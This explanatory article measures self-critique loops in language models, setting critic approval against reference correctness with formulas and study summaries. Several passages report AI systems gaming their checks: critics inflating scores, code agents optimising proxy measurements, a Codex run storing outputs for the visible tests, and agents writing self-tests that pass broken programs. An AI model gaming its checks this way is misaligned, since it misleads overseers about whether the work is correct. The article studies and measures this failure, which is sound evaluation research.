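# Measuring Self-Critique Loops: Critic Approval versus Reference Scores

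## What is a self-critique loop, and what does its approval measure?

A self-critique loop is a procedure for improving a language model's output. One call to a model writes a draft, a second call criticises it and gives a verdict, and the first model then revises. The cycle repeats until the verdict is favourable or the loop runs out of rounds. Developers use such loops for code, question answering and prose. The easiest thing to measure is the share of outputs the critic ends up approving, but finding out whether those outputs are correct takes evidence from outside the loop.

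The method took its current form in 2023. *Self-Refine* (Madaan et al., 2023) had a single model write, criticise and rewrite its own outputs on seven kinds of task, with no additional training. *Reflexion* (Shinn et al., 2023) divided the work among three model roles and carried written notes about failures from one attempt to the next.

### The parts of the loop

The generator is the model call that writes and revises the draft. It receives the task and produces a first draft. The critic then receives the task and the draft. The critic may be the same model with a different prompt, as in *Self-Refine*, or a different model.

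The critic returns a critique and a verdict. The generator uses the critique to revise its draft. Madaan and colleagues prompted for feedback that identified something concrete and proposed a change. In one of their examples, the draft program sums the numbers from 1 to N by adding them one at a time. The feedback calls this slow and suggests the formula n(n+1)/2, which the rewritten program uses. The program running the loop reads the verdict. In *SciDER* (2026), a system that automates steps of scientific research, the verdict is either PASS or REVISE. In the loop studied in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026), the program checks whether the critic's reply begins with "APPROVED". Other critics return a number, which the loop compares with a threshold.

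If the critic's verdict is unfavourable, the generator revises its draft and the critic judges the new version. Madaan and colleagues gave the generator all the previous drafts and feedback when it revised, so that it would be less likely to repeat a mistake.

A self-critique loop usually stops when the critic approves the draft or when the loop reaches a cap on the number of rounds. The cap was four iterations in *Self-Refine* and is two retries by default in *SciDER*. Shrivastava notes that in practice the cap is often the only stopping rule. His own loop can also stop when successive drafts hardly differ in meaning or when a measured quality score no longer rises. A loop that reaches its cap generally returns its last draft anyway, so the critic may not have approved the final output.

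*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) separates loops that exit on a subjective judgement of quality from loops that exit on a deterministic check, such as a test suite or a schema validator. Approval means more in the second kind, to the extent that the check covers the task. Some loops fall in between, such as the programming agent in *Reflexion*, which runs real tests that the model wrote.

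### A working example: Claude Code's /goal command

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, in which the model Claude reads files, edits them and runs commands over many turns. It has had a built-in loop of this kind since May 2026, when Anthropic's *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026) announced the /goal command. The user types /goal followed by a condition, such as "all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean", the example in the command's manual page, Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*. A lint step automatically checks for suspect or untidy code.

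The condition doubles as the first instruction, so Claude starts work at once. At the end of a turn, a second and smaller model, by default Anthropic's Haiku, receives the condition together with the conversation up to that point. This evaluator returns one of three verdicts with a short reason. On "not yet met", Claude takes another turn and uses the reason as guidance. On "met", Claude Code clears the goal and writes an "achieved" entry into the transcript. On "impossible", it clears the goal and writes a "failed" entry. (VentureBeat, covering the launch, described only two possible decisions, done or not done, so older accounts of the command may lack the third.)

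In the terms used above, Claude is the generator, the small model is the critic, and the draft is whatever state the files are in when a turn ends. Anthropic states that the critic runs no commands and opens no files, and judges only what Claude has shown in the conversation. If Claude ran the tests, the critic can read their output, but it has no way to check a bare statement that the tests pass. Anthropic therefore advises writing conditions that Claude's own output can demonstrate, with a measurable end state and a named check such as "npm test exits 0".

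The evaluator also relies on the conversation to enforce a round limit. The user sets the limit by adding a clause like "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition, and the evaluator judges Claude's reports of its progress against that clause. Claude Code also imposes one limit of its own. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, the mechanism /goal runs on, Claude Code overrides the evaluator after eight refusals in a row during which Claude has used no tool.

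The same guide describes an experimental alternative that lets the checking model read files and run commands for up to 50 turns of tool use. Anthropic recommends it when the answer depends on the actual state of the codebase. For a goal like "all tests pass", the cheaper evaluator is often adequate because the evidence is in the transcript. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) found the same split. A strong transcript-reading judge made no false acceptances on a task whose success could be checked from the work itself, but on an open-ended task, 44% of the cycles it accepted had made the real outcome worse. In an example from *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and processed a $686 refund, but the database has no record of it. A critic that reads only the conversation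 would judge the ending satisfactory.

### What can be recorded about a run

Claude Code's status view for a goal lists the condition, the time elapsed, the number of turns evaluated, the tokens used (the units of text by which providers bill) and the evaluator's latest reason. All of these describe the process. Four quantities are worth recording for any self-critique loop.

The first is the final verdict. Its average over many tasks is the approval rate, A, the share of outputs the critic accepts. The denominator should include runs that ended as impossible, hit the limit or stopped for some other reason. Claude Code logs a goal as achieved only if the evaluator approved it, so counting only achieved goals gives an approval rate of 100% whatever the quality of the work.

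Another measure is the number of rounds the loop uses. This is a fair measure of computation but an ambiguous measure of quality, because a loop that ends after one round may have had an excellent first draft or a critic that approves weak drafts.

Some critics also give a numeric score. *SciDER*'s critic, for instance, attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each of three aspects of the work. A score is more fine-grained than a yes or no, but it comes from the same critic and has the same blind spots. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) treats the critic's score as an approximation of human ratings, which the researchers collected separately.

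The last quantity is the reference score, C, the share of outputs that are correct according to a reference. A reference is evidence of correctness that does not depend on the critic, such as an answer key, executed tests or blind ratings by experts. A single run is scored as either right or wrong. Obtaining the score takes resources, and Shrivastava sensibly counts the tokens used to measure final quality separately from those the loop needs to run.

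### Right or wrong, approved or rejected

When the same outputs have both a critic's verdict and a reference, we can calculate the other measures from a table with four cells. In an invented example, a critic gives one verdict on each of 100 drafts, and someone then checks all 100 against an answer key.

| | Critic approves | Critic rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right according to the reference | 63 | 7 | 70 |
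| Wrong according to the reference | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The approval rate A is 78% (bottom row), and the reference score C is 70% (right-hand column). Because the 100 drafts are a sample, C should have a confidence interval, a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For 70 correct drafts out of 100, the 95% interval is about 60% to 78%.

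The critic's true-approval rate, t, is the share of right outputs it approves, here 63 of 70, or 90%. Its false-approval rate, f, is the share of wrong outputs it approves, here 15 of 30, or 50%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) calls these rates sensitivity and false-positive rate. The critic's discrimination, also known as Youden's J, is J = t − f, which is 0.40 here. A critic with a J of zero approves wrong outputs at the same rate as right ones, so its verdict carries no information about correctness. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) equivalently write J as one minus the chance of accepting something invalid minus the chance of rejecting something valid.

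The approval gap is the difference between A and C, which is 8 percentage points in this table. The gap is small even though the critic approved half of the wrong drafts, because the 7 right drafts it rejected offset some of the 15 wrong ones it approved. The gap alone therefore doesn't show how good the critic is.

Of the 78 approved drafts, 15 (19%) are wrong. That figure is useful to whoever receives the approved drafts, and some papers call it a false-positive rate, but it is not f, the share of wrong drafts that the critic approves. *Reflexion* (Shinn et al.), where the critic was a set of up to six tests that the model wrote for itself, reports false-positive rates of 1.4% on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP, two benchmarks of Python programming problems. Both are the share of passing programs that were wrong. A rough calculation from the paper's other MBPP figures puts f at about one half,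 assuming that those figures describe the final programs, 77% of which were correct.

### Why approval is attractive, and where it misleads

The critic's approval is a reasonable signal for deciding when to stop a loop. It arrives seconds after the draft and costs little. Anthropic describes the cost of /goal's evaluator as typically negligible next to that of the main model. Approval is also available for essays, plans and open-ended research, where no answer key exists. As Wu and colleagues point out, the true validity of a plan is generally unavailable once a system is in use, so the decision to stop must rest on what the system can observe.

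The same verdict becomes a problem when a report uses it to measure quality. The loop revises until the critic approves, so a high approval rate is expected and shows that the loop met its stopping condition on most tasks. In the table above, the 22 rejected drafts would go back to the generator for revision and then get another verdict. Each new verdict is another chance for approval, whether or not the revision fixed anything.

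Wu and colleagues give an example of a self-critique loop that breaks a valid plan. The critic mistakenly rejects the plan, the revision makes it invalid, and the critic then approves the invalid version. The log shows a rejection, a revision and an approval, just as it would for a successful correction. Only checking both versions against a reference would distinguish the two cases.

Approval can also be misleadingly low. Shrivastava ran a loop on 60 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents, and compared different stopping rules on the same drafts. When the critic's approval was the only way to finish early, runs lasted an average of 6.0 rounds, the maximum. The critic almost never approved a draft, yet the final answers scored 0.67 out of 1 when the same small model graded them against the correct answers, and the first-round answers scored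 no worse. The approval rate from that loop would have been almost useless as a measure of answer quality.

Over-approval is the more familiar failure, and *Self-Refine* includes an example. On grade-school math problems, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" 94% of the time, while it solved about 75% of the problems. Even if the other 6% of critiques had all been of wrong solutions, the critic would still have approved at least three quarters of the wrong ones. As a result, the loop raised the solve rate only from 74.8% to 75.0%. When Madaan and colleagues supplied an outside signal of whether the current answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

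## How can approval rise while correctness hardly changes?

An approval rate depends on both the quality of the outputs and the leniency of the critic. If the critic becomes more lenient, the rate rises even if the outputs don't change. Repeated verdicts within a loop can also raise the rate, even if the critic doesn't change. Simple algebra separates these causes, and a worked example shows that they can make approval rates rank two loops in the wrong order.

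### The approval formula

Suppose a critic gives one verdict on each output, with t and f as its approval rates for right and wrong outputs. The right outputs it approves make up a share tC of the total, and the wrong ones f(1 − C). Together:

A = tC + f(1 − C)

The 100 drafts in the earlier table had C = 0.70, t = 0.90 and f = 0.50. The formula gives 0.63 + 0.15 = 0.78, which matches the 78 approvals.

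Gathering the terms that contain C gives A = f + JC, where J = t − f is the critic's discrimination. The approval rate for a batch with no correct outputs is f, and J is the extra approval gained per point of real improvement. With J = 0.40, a generator that improves by 10 points gains only 4 points of approval. For this reason, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend J for choosing between automatic judges. J runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that reversing the critic's verdicts would improve them. For reporting, they prefer balanced accuracy, the average of t and 1 − f, which carries the same information on a scale from 0 to 1.

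The formula also shows how A can change while C stays the same. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, judge programs written by another model, with hidden unit tests as the reference. About 30% of the programs were right. Under a strict prompt, the judge approved 10% of the right programs and none of the wrong ones. Under a more balanced prompt, it approved 97% of the right ones and 92% of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate was therefore 3% with the strict prompt and more than 90% with the balanced one, although the code was no better. J was 0.10 with the strict prompt and 0.05 with the balanced one, so neither approval rate carried much information about whether the programs were right.

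If t and f stay constant and J is positive, A and C move in the same direction. So if approval on single verdicts rises while correctness stays flat, t or f must have changed. Loops complicate this because they count an output as approved if any one of several verdicts was favourable.

### The approval gap and its ceiling

Subtracting C from both sides of the formula gives the approval gap:

A − C = f(1 − C) − (1 − t)C

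The gap between approval and correctness is the share of outputs that are wrong but approved, minus the share that are right but rejected. It can therefore be no larger than 1 − C, the share of outputs that are wrong, and it reaches that maximum only when the critic approves every output.

Approval can overstate correctness most when the generator is weak or the tasks are hard, because only a wrong output can be falsely approved. If a generator gets 95% of its tasks right, a critic that approves everything overstates correctness by 5 points. If it gets 20% right, the overstatement can reach 80 points. Zhou derives the same limit and found a gap of 0.74 for a model that got about 20% of its answers right, and 0.09 in a setting where the model could reason step by step and got 84% right.

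Difficulty matters here only because it affects the generator's accuracy. On the two hardest levels of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, one of Zhou's models still got 64% right, and the gap was again only 0.09. The gap can also be well below its ceiling, since a generator that is mostly wrong produces no gap if the critic rejects its mistakes. It can even be negative, reaching −C when the critic approves nothing. It was close to −C in Shrivastava's HotpotQA loop, where the critic almost never approved a draft.

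### Repair and damage

Correctness changes inside a loop only when the generator revises something. The repair rate, r, is the chance that a revision turns a wrong output right. The damage rate, d, is the chance that it turns a right output wrong. If the generator revises every output, the change in C is

r(1 − C) − dC

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 open-weight models to reconsider their own answers once, with no outside evidence, and measured how often they repaired wrong answers and damaged right ones. Two of the results show how much starting accuracy matters. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, Llama-3.1-8B repaired 35% of its wrong answers and damaged 19% of its right ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B also repaired 35% but damaged only 5%. Yet the small model's accuracy rose by 25.5 points and the large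 one's fell by 1.1, because the small model started with 17% of its answers right and the large one with 89%. The large model therefore had few mistakes to repair and many right answers to damage.

Reitich (2026) makes the same point with a break-even condition in *Correction and Corruption*. Revision raises accuracy only if the repair rate r is greater than d × C/(1 − C), where d is the damage rate and C is the share of answers that were correct before revision. At 75% correct, the repair rate must be more than three times the damage rate, and at 95% correct, more than nineteen times. Reitich also warns against treating the rates as properties of a model. When Llama 3.2 re-solved arithmetic problems after being shown Mistral's worked solutions, it repaired 40% of its wrong answers and damaged 27% of its right ones. With the roles swapped, Mistral repaired 80% and damaged 6%.

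In a self-critique loop the critic decides which outputs the generator revises, so only rejected ones can change. The first revision then changes C by

r(1 − f)(1 − C) − d(1 − t)C

A high t protects correct drafts from being damaged by revision, and a low f sends more wrong drafts back for repair. A lenient critic approves most of the wrong drafts, so few of them get repaired.

### Three rounds with a strict critic

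Suppose the generator gets 60 of 100 first drafts right, the repair rate is 0.2, and the damage rate is 0.1. Both rates are plausible, though the repair rate is a little pessimistic: in six settings that Zhang details, repair ran from 21% to 48% and damage from 1% to 19%. The critic judges up to three drafts per task, with a revision after each of the first two rejections. The loop ends when the critic approves a draft. If the critic rejects the third draft, that draft becomes the final output anyway.

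The example makes the strong assumption that the critic's chance of approving a draft depends only on whether that draft is right, not on the task or on earlier verdicts. It also assumes that the repair and damage rates stay the same from round to round. Wu and colleagues make much the same simplifications in their model of the loop and call them local approximations, since a critic may err more often on some plans than on others.

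The strict critic has t = 0.9 and f = 0.5, so in the first round it approves 54 of the 60 right drafts and 20 of the 40 wrong ones, 74 in all. The other 26 drafts, 6 right and 20 wrong, go back to the generator. Revision repairs 4 of the wrong drafts and damages 0.6 of the right ones, so the critic's next batch contains 9.4 right drafts and 16.6 wrong ones. (Fractional counts are averages over many batches of 100 tasks.) The same steps then repeat.

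| Strict critic | Drafts judged (right / wrong) | Newly approved (right / wrong) | Approved so far | Right, of all 100 outputs | Right, of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 60 / 40 | 54 / 20 | 74% | 60% | 73% |
| Round 2 | 9.4 / 16.6 | 8.5 / 8.3 | 91% | 63% | 69% |
| Round 3 | 2.5 / 6.7 | 2.3 / 3.4 | 96% | 65% | 67% |

Approval rises by 22 points and correctness by 5, so the approval gap grows from 14 points to 31, close to its ceiling of 35. The share of approved outputs that are correct falls from 73% to 67%, so approval becomes a less reliable sign of correctness.

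Correctness rises here only because the damage rate is low. If revision damaged 80% of the right drafts it touched, the first revision would lower correctness from 60% to 59%, but approval would still rise from 74% to 89% in the next round of verdicts. Wu and colleagues measured damage rates between 0.79 and 0.94 in stress tests where the revising model worked from a corrupted copy of the problem.

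### The same tasks with a lenient critic

If the critic instead has t = 0.95 and f = 0.9 and everything else stays the same, it approves 93 of the first drafts, including 36 of the 40 wrong ones.

| Lenient critic | Drafts judged (right / wrong) | Newly approved (right / wrong) | Approved so far | Right, of all 100 outputs | Right, of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 60 / 40 | 57 / 36 | 93% | 60% | 61.3% |
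| Round 2 | 3.5 / 3.5 | 3.3 / 3.2 | 99.5% | 60.5% | 60.6% |
| Round 3 | 0.2 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 | 99.96% | 60.6% | 60.6% |

Only 7 drafts go back for revision after the first round, so revision can correct very few outputs. Approval ends at almost 100%, while 60.6% of the outputs are correct.

A developer who compared the two loops by approval would pick the lenient critic, which has an approval rate of 99.96% against the strict critic's 96%. Its loop would also need fewer revisions, about 8 per 100 tasks against 35, but would deliver about 4 fewer correct outputs per 100 tasks.

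### Repeated chances of a false approval

Repeated verdicts can raise approval even without revision. Suppose the generator returns every rejected draft unchanged, so the repair and damage rates are both zero. The strict critic still approves 74 drafts after one round, 89 after two and 95 after three, while the number of correct drafts stays at 60. If a wrong draft passes each verdict with probability f, its chance of passing at least one of n independent verdicts is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 0.5, that chance is 87.5% after three verdicts, and for any f above zero it approaches 100% as n grows.

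The approval recorded at the end of the loop is therefore much less informative than a single verdict from the critic. In the strict example, by the end of the third round the loop has approved 32 of the 35 wrong final outputs and nearly all of the correct ones. Treated as a single judge, the loop has a true-approval rate of almost 1.00 and a false-approval rate of 0.90. Its discrimination is about 0.09, compared with 0.40 for one verdict from the critic.

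*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) treats this as a general problem of reusing a verifier. A verifier that is reliable on isolated queries can still accumulate false acceptances when a generator keeps searching for outputs it will accept. The paper proposes a stopping procedure that needs labelled past runs, which is discussed later with the other stopping rules.

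Later approvals are also less accurate. Of the drafts that the strict critic approves, 73% are right in round 1, 50% in round 2 and 40% in round 3. The share falls because the critic has already approved most of the right drafts, and most of those left are wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes the same pattern in code generation with imperfect tests, in which a correct solution becomes less likely and a false positive more likely with each further attempt. When the penalty for a false positive was ten times the reward for a correct solution, the best number of attempts was zero for almost every model.

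### Selection of the outputs a critic tends to approve

So far we have assumed that every wrong draft has the same chance of approval. Real critics catch some kinds of mistake nearly every time and miss others nearly every time, and f is only the average. Suppose the critic approves half of the wrong drafts with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The average is still 0.5, but nine out of ten approved wrong drafts contain the kind of mistake the critic usually misses. If the same critic judged those approved wrong drafts again, it would approve 82% of them.

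Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyzes systems that require several approvals in a row. In one calculation, half of the answers are right, and the verifier approves all the right ones and on average 30% of the wrong ones. If the verdicts were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five checks would be right. With a moderate correlation between verdicts, 95.3% would be right, and there would be about twenty times as many errors. Such correlation is easy to find in practice. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, were each approved by at least six of eight language-model judges.

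The independence assumption could overstate or understate the growth of false approvals in a real loop. The wrong drafts that come back are mostly ones the critic can catch, so judging unchanged drafts repeatedly approves fewer wrong drafts than independence predicts. After three rounds, the critic has approved 64% of them in the half-and-half case, compared with 87.5% under independence. But the generator revises drafts in response to the critique. A rewrite that removes what the critic objected to but leaves the underlying mistake turns a draft the critic would catch into one it would miss.

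Selection is also what makes a critic useful. The drafts that the strict critic approves in the first round are 73% right, compared with 60% for the whole batch. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that approval multiplies the odds that an output is right by t/f. The odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. The strict critic multiplies them by 1.8, which gives 73%, and the lenient critic multiplies them by 1.06, which gives 61%. Iyengar shows that if a system discards rejected drafts and keeps sampling new ones, its success rate approaches these same figures with more attempts but never exceeds them. The strict loop in the example ends lower, at 65%, because revising a wrong draft succeeds one time in five, while a fresh draft is right six times in ten.

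These effects are instances of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*). Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested the law on reward models, which score text by how much people are likely to prefer it. Pushing the score higher first improved the text and then made it worse, as judged by a stronger model standing in for people. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines over-optimisation as that later stage, where the score rises and true quality falls. The strict example does not reach that stage, but the version with 80% damage does.

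### When approval does track quality

Approval compares two configurations fairly when the critic discriminates well and has the same t and f for both. Collot and colleagues show that the difference in approval is then J times the difference in correctness. A 5-point improvement in correctness raises approval by 4 points if J = 0.8, but by only half a point if J = 0.1, which sampling noise would hide in most evaluations.

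If t or f differs between the configurations, the difference in approval includes the extra terms (t₂ − t₁)C₂ + (f₂ − f₁)(1 − C₂), where the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the two configurations and C is correctness. At 70% correct, an increase of 0.1 in f adds 3 points of approval. With J = 0.4, a real improvement of 7.5 points in correctness would add the same amount.

Changing the critic's prompt or model breaks the condition, and so does changing the round limit, even with the same critic. The strict loop's approval rate would be 74% with a limit of one verdict and 96% with a limit of three. A fresh verdict on every final output removes this distortion. If verdicts were independent, the strict critic would approve 76% of the 100 final outputs, up from 74% of the first drafts. This is the 2-point rise that J = 0.4 implies for a 5-point improvement in correctness. The lenient critic would approve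 93% both before and after. Fresh verdicts make each loop's progress easier to see, but the lenient critic's loop would still have the higher approval rate.

Even with a fixed critic, the false-approval rate can change with the generator, because different generators make different mistakes. On three sets of programming problems, Iyengar found that verifiers' false-approval rates rose with the generator's capability. Comparing a strong generator with a weak one by approval would then overstate the strong one's advantage. Zhou found a larger shift after training a model against its own verdicts, with the original judge's f rising from 0.65 to 0.91.

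Even a change of prompt may be enough to raise approval without much change in correctness. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) compares an automatic scorer with a language model's reference ratings in six experimental conditions. The share of the scorer's positive calls that the reference confirmed ranged from 79% (of 34 calls) to 97% (of 29 calls). The scorer's error rates may have differed less than this range suggests, because the samples are small and the share also depends on how common true positives are in each condition. Checking the scorer in only one condition could not have shown whether its error rates differed.

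## What happened in experiments that recorded both signals?

The worked example in the last section used invented error rates that stayed the same from round to round. A handful of experiments have studied real loops by recording both the loop's own verdict on each draft and a reference score for the same draft. In most of them, the loop's verdicts looked much better than the reference scores, and in some the reference scores fell.

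### Essay scores that human raters did not share

In the oldest of these experiments, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Jane Pan, He He, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng had two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, edit 23 human-written college application essays. The same model acted as both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge wrote feedback and scored the essay from 1 to 10, and the author rewrote it. Afterwards, three human raters scored each version using the judge's rubric. Raters saw one essay at a time, without the dialogue that produced it, and no one rated two versions of the same essay.

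The GPT-3.5 judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Over the next rounds of revision, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off well above the human scores, which dropped in the final round. The two sets of scores agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation, where both kept rising. For depth, detail and style, the human scores stopped improving after one revision or got worse. The GPT-4 judge's scores were also too high, but the gap was smaller and the human scores improved in the later rounds.

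Jane Pan and colleagues tested whether the inflation came from language models being lenient graders by giving the essays to a copy of the judge that had no access to the dialogue and no influence on the revisions. With GPT-3.5, the copy's scores stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation came from taking part in the loop. The researchers also varied whether the author and the judge saw one or three earlier rounds. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was clear when both saw the same history, and wider when that history was longer. When they saw different amounts, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but with only 23 essays per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gap.

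The essay experiment covers one kind of text and two long-outdated models. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, by Pan, Jones and colleagues, studied a related problem at about the same time. An agent that rewrote its tweets to raise engagement also made them more toxic. The toxicity was a side effect, whereas the essay judge and the human raters were scoring the same thing. Later experiments add newer models, less subjective references, and counts of wrong outputs the critic approved.

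### Wrong answers approved over five rounds

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran a loop on questions about medical images, using six small open-weight vision-language models. Each model answered a question, then judged its own answer in a fresh context. The prompt for the next attempt included the verdict and explanation. Each model did 696 runs of up to five rounds on two datasets, one of pathology images and one of radiology images.

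By the fifth round, the critic had approved a wrong answer at least once in 75.9% to 98.5% of runs that began with one, depending on the model. Final accuracy fell for five of the six models. Qwen3-VL-8B lost the most, 17.2 points, while HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B's accuracy changed by only 0.3 points.

The false-approval figures count a run as soon as one false approval occurs, so they can only rise with each round. In a larger experiment in the same paper, with 6,000 runs across five datasets, the critics falsely approved 88% of the initially wrong cases at some point. On a single verdict, these models approve 71% of wrong answers on average. Five independent verdicts at that rate would produce at least one false approval in 99.8% of cases, so the 88% figure fits the earlier point that a critic's repeated verdicts are correlated. Most of the falsely approved cases were approved at the first verdict,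 and later rounds added 9 to 15 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

Revision corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, and average accuracy over the 6,000 runs fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. The prompt's wording may explain some of that fall. The revision template reports the critic's verdict and then asks for "a corrected answer" regardless of the verdict, which can lead the model to change answers the critic has approved.

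Jin and colleagues then repeated the 6,000 runs with a stricter critic built from the same model. When the critic is about to approve an answer, the model answers the question again without seeing the first answer. If the two answers disagree, it turns the disagreement into one specific question about the image and checks the image to answer it. The approval stands only if the observation supports the original answer. False approvals fell from 88% to 43% of initially wrong cases, and accuracy ended at 41.3%, almost the same as at the start. So the stricter critic stopped the loop from doing harm but did not make it useful, and it needed about nine model calls per question.

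The reference scores here are fairly reliable. A language model compared each answer with the dataset's answer without seeing the image or the critic's verdict, and an expert agreed with its judgment in 98 of 100 sampled cases. The experiment is more limited in the size of its models and in its task, which was giving short answers to questions about images.

### Stopping too early, or on the wrong draft

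In some loops no critic gives a separate verdict, and the model's decision to stop revising counts as its approval. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) tested 34 models this way on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. GPT-4.1 checked the answers, and experts who reviewed 854 of the checklist items found 96% appropriate.

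The models typically stopped at the third or fourth of five turns, with most of their answers still failing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, went from a 29.5% pass rate on its first answers to 31.3% by the fifth turn. GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 8.1% to 7.9%. Law was a partial exception, with Claude Opus 4.1 gaining 7.8 points. An answer had to meet every criterion to pass, so these figures would not reflect an answer that improved on several criteria but still missed one.

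A loop can also produce a good draft and then fail to return it. In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, Tripathy and Krishnan (2026) had Qwen3-VL-4B draw a box around whatever a phrase describes, such as "the back of a zebra looking to the left". The model then sees its box drawn on the image and revises it, twice. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the reference box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

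An earlier version of the paper reported that, after training for this task, the loop raised accuracy on 505 test images from 79.6% to 82.0%. But that score took the best of the three boxes for each image, and only the answer key shows which box is best. Tripathy and Krishnan rescored the same runs with rules that a working system could apply:

| Rule for choosing the box | Model trained on worked corrections | Same model after further reinforcement learning |
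|---|---|---|
| First box, no revision | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Last box | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| Stop when the box barely moves | 68.5% | 75.6% |
| Box the model is most confident in | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| Best box according to the answer key | 82.0% | 82.0% |

Every usable rule did worse than not revising. The original model, without the extra training, got the last box right only 17.0% of the time. The model's confidence in a box had a correlation of only about 0.22 with how well the box fitted, so the critic's signal was too weak to find the good drafts. The model also made little use of the feedback. When Tripathy and Krishnan drew the correct box on the image in place of the model's own, the model fixed 14% to 18% of its misses, compared with 11% to 13% without the hint. They tested one family of small models with only two revisions, and a separately trained critic might do better. But the scoring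 mistake could occur in any experiment that keeps the best of several rounds.

### Loops that optimise a measurement

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study by Zhao, Srikanth, Wu and Jiang at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, suggests that these problems persist even when a program, rather than a language model, supplies the signal. The study's agents revised code for up to 100 steps and kept the version that scored best on an easy-to-run measurement. The researchers then measured the result in a more realistic setting that the agents never saw.

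In 43 of the experiment's 53 tasks, the agent sped up a GPU kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor. The easier measurement was the kernel's speed in isolation, and the realistic one was the speed of training a whole model that used it. In the other 10 tasks, on problems such as scheduling and packing, the agent saw its score on some test cases and the researchers scored its code on the full set. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, with three runs for each combination of model, task and setting.

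Overall, 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of the others improved the proxy measurement without improving the realistic one. On the kernel tasks, the share that improved in isolation exceeded the share that improved real training by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and 57.8 at step 100. The paper calls all such cases reward hacking, which is a little strong, because they include kernels that run faster alone but make no difference to total training time, and that can happen without any exploit.

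The study also tried self-critique as a remedy. At certain points the agent reviewed its own history of edits and scores for signs that it was exploiting the measurement, and any warning went into later prompts. The table gives the share of optimisations that improved only the cheap measurement:

| When the agent reviews its work | Kernel tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
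| After a step, with 10% probability | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a step, with 15% probability | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a step, with 20% probability | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

There is no obvious reason a review would help at 15% but not at 10% or 20%, so some of this is probably noise. Reviewing after each new best score had the largest effect, but it helped on the kernels and hurt on the other tasks.

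*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 30 larger programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests combined the same features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The gap did not close as the agents kept working, and the worst gaps often grew. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size.

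In one run, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote a C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a table of stored outputs for the visible test programs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Because the search selected by visible score, it kept the table instead of the genuine compiler.

The gap can be wider still when the agent writes its own tests. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.5, write programs to play five Atari games, along with tests of those programs. After ten rounds, all 35 programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests, yet 15 of them played worse than random moves. Six of those 15 were in Pong, where random play scores close to the minimum, so the shortfall there was tiny.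 The hidden games also included changes that the agents could not observe, such as actions that sometimes repeat, which would have widened the gap even with tests written in good faith. Neither caveat easily explains how the scores changed over time. In one Breakout run, the hidden score went from 17.6 to 7.5, then to 18.1 and then to 12.2, while the pass rate on the agent's own tests stayed near 100%.

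### Loops in which both signals improved

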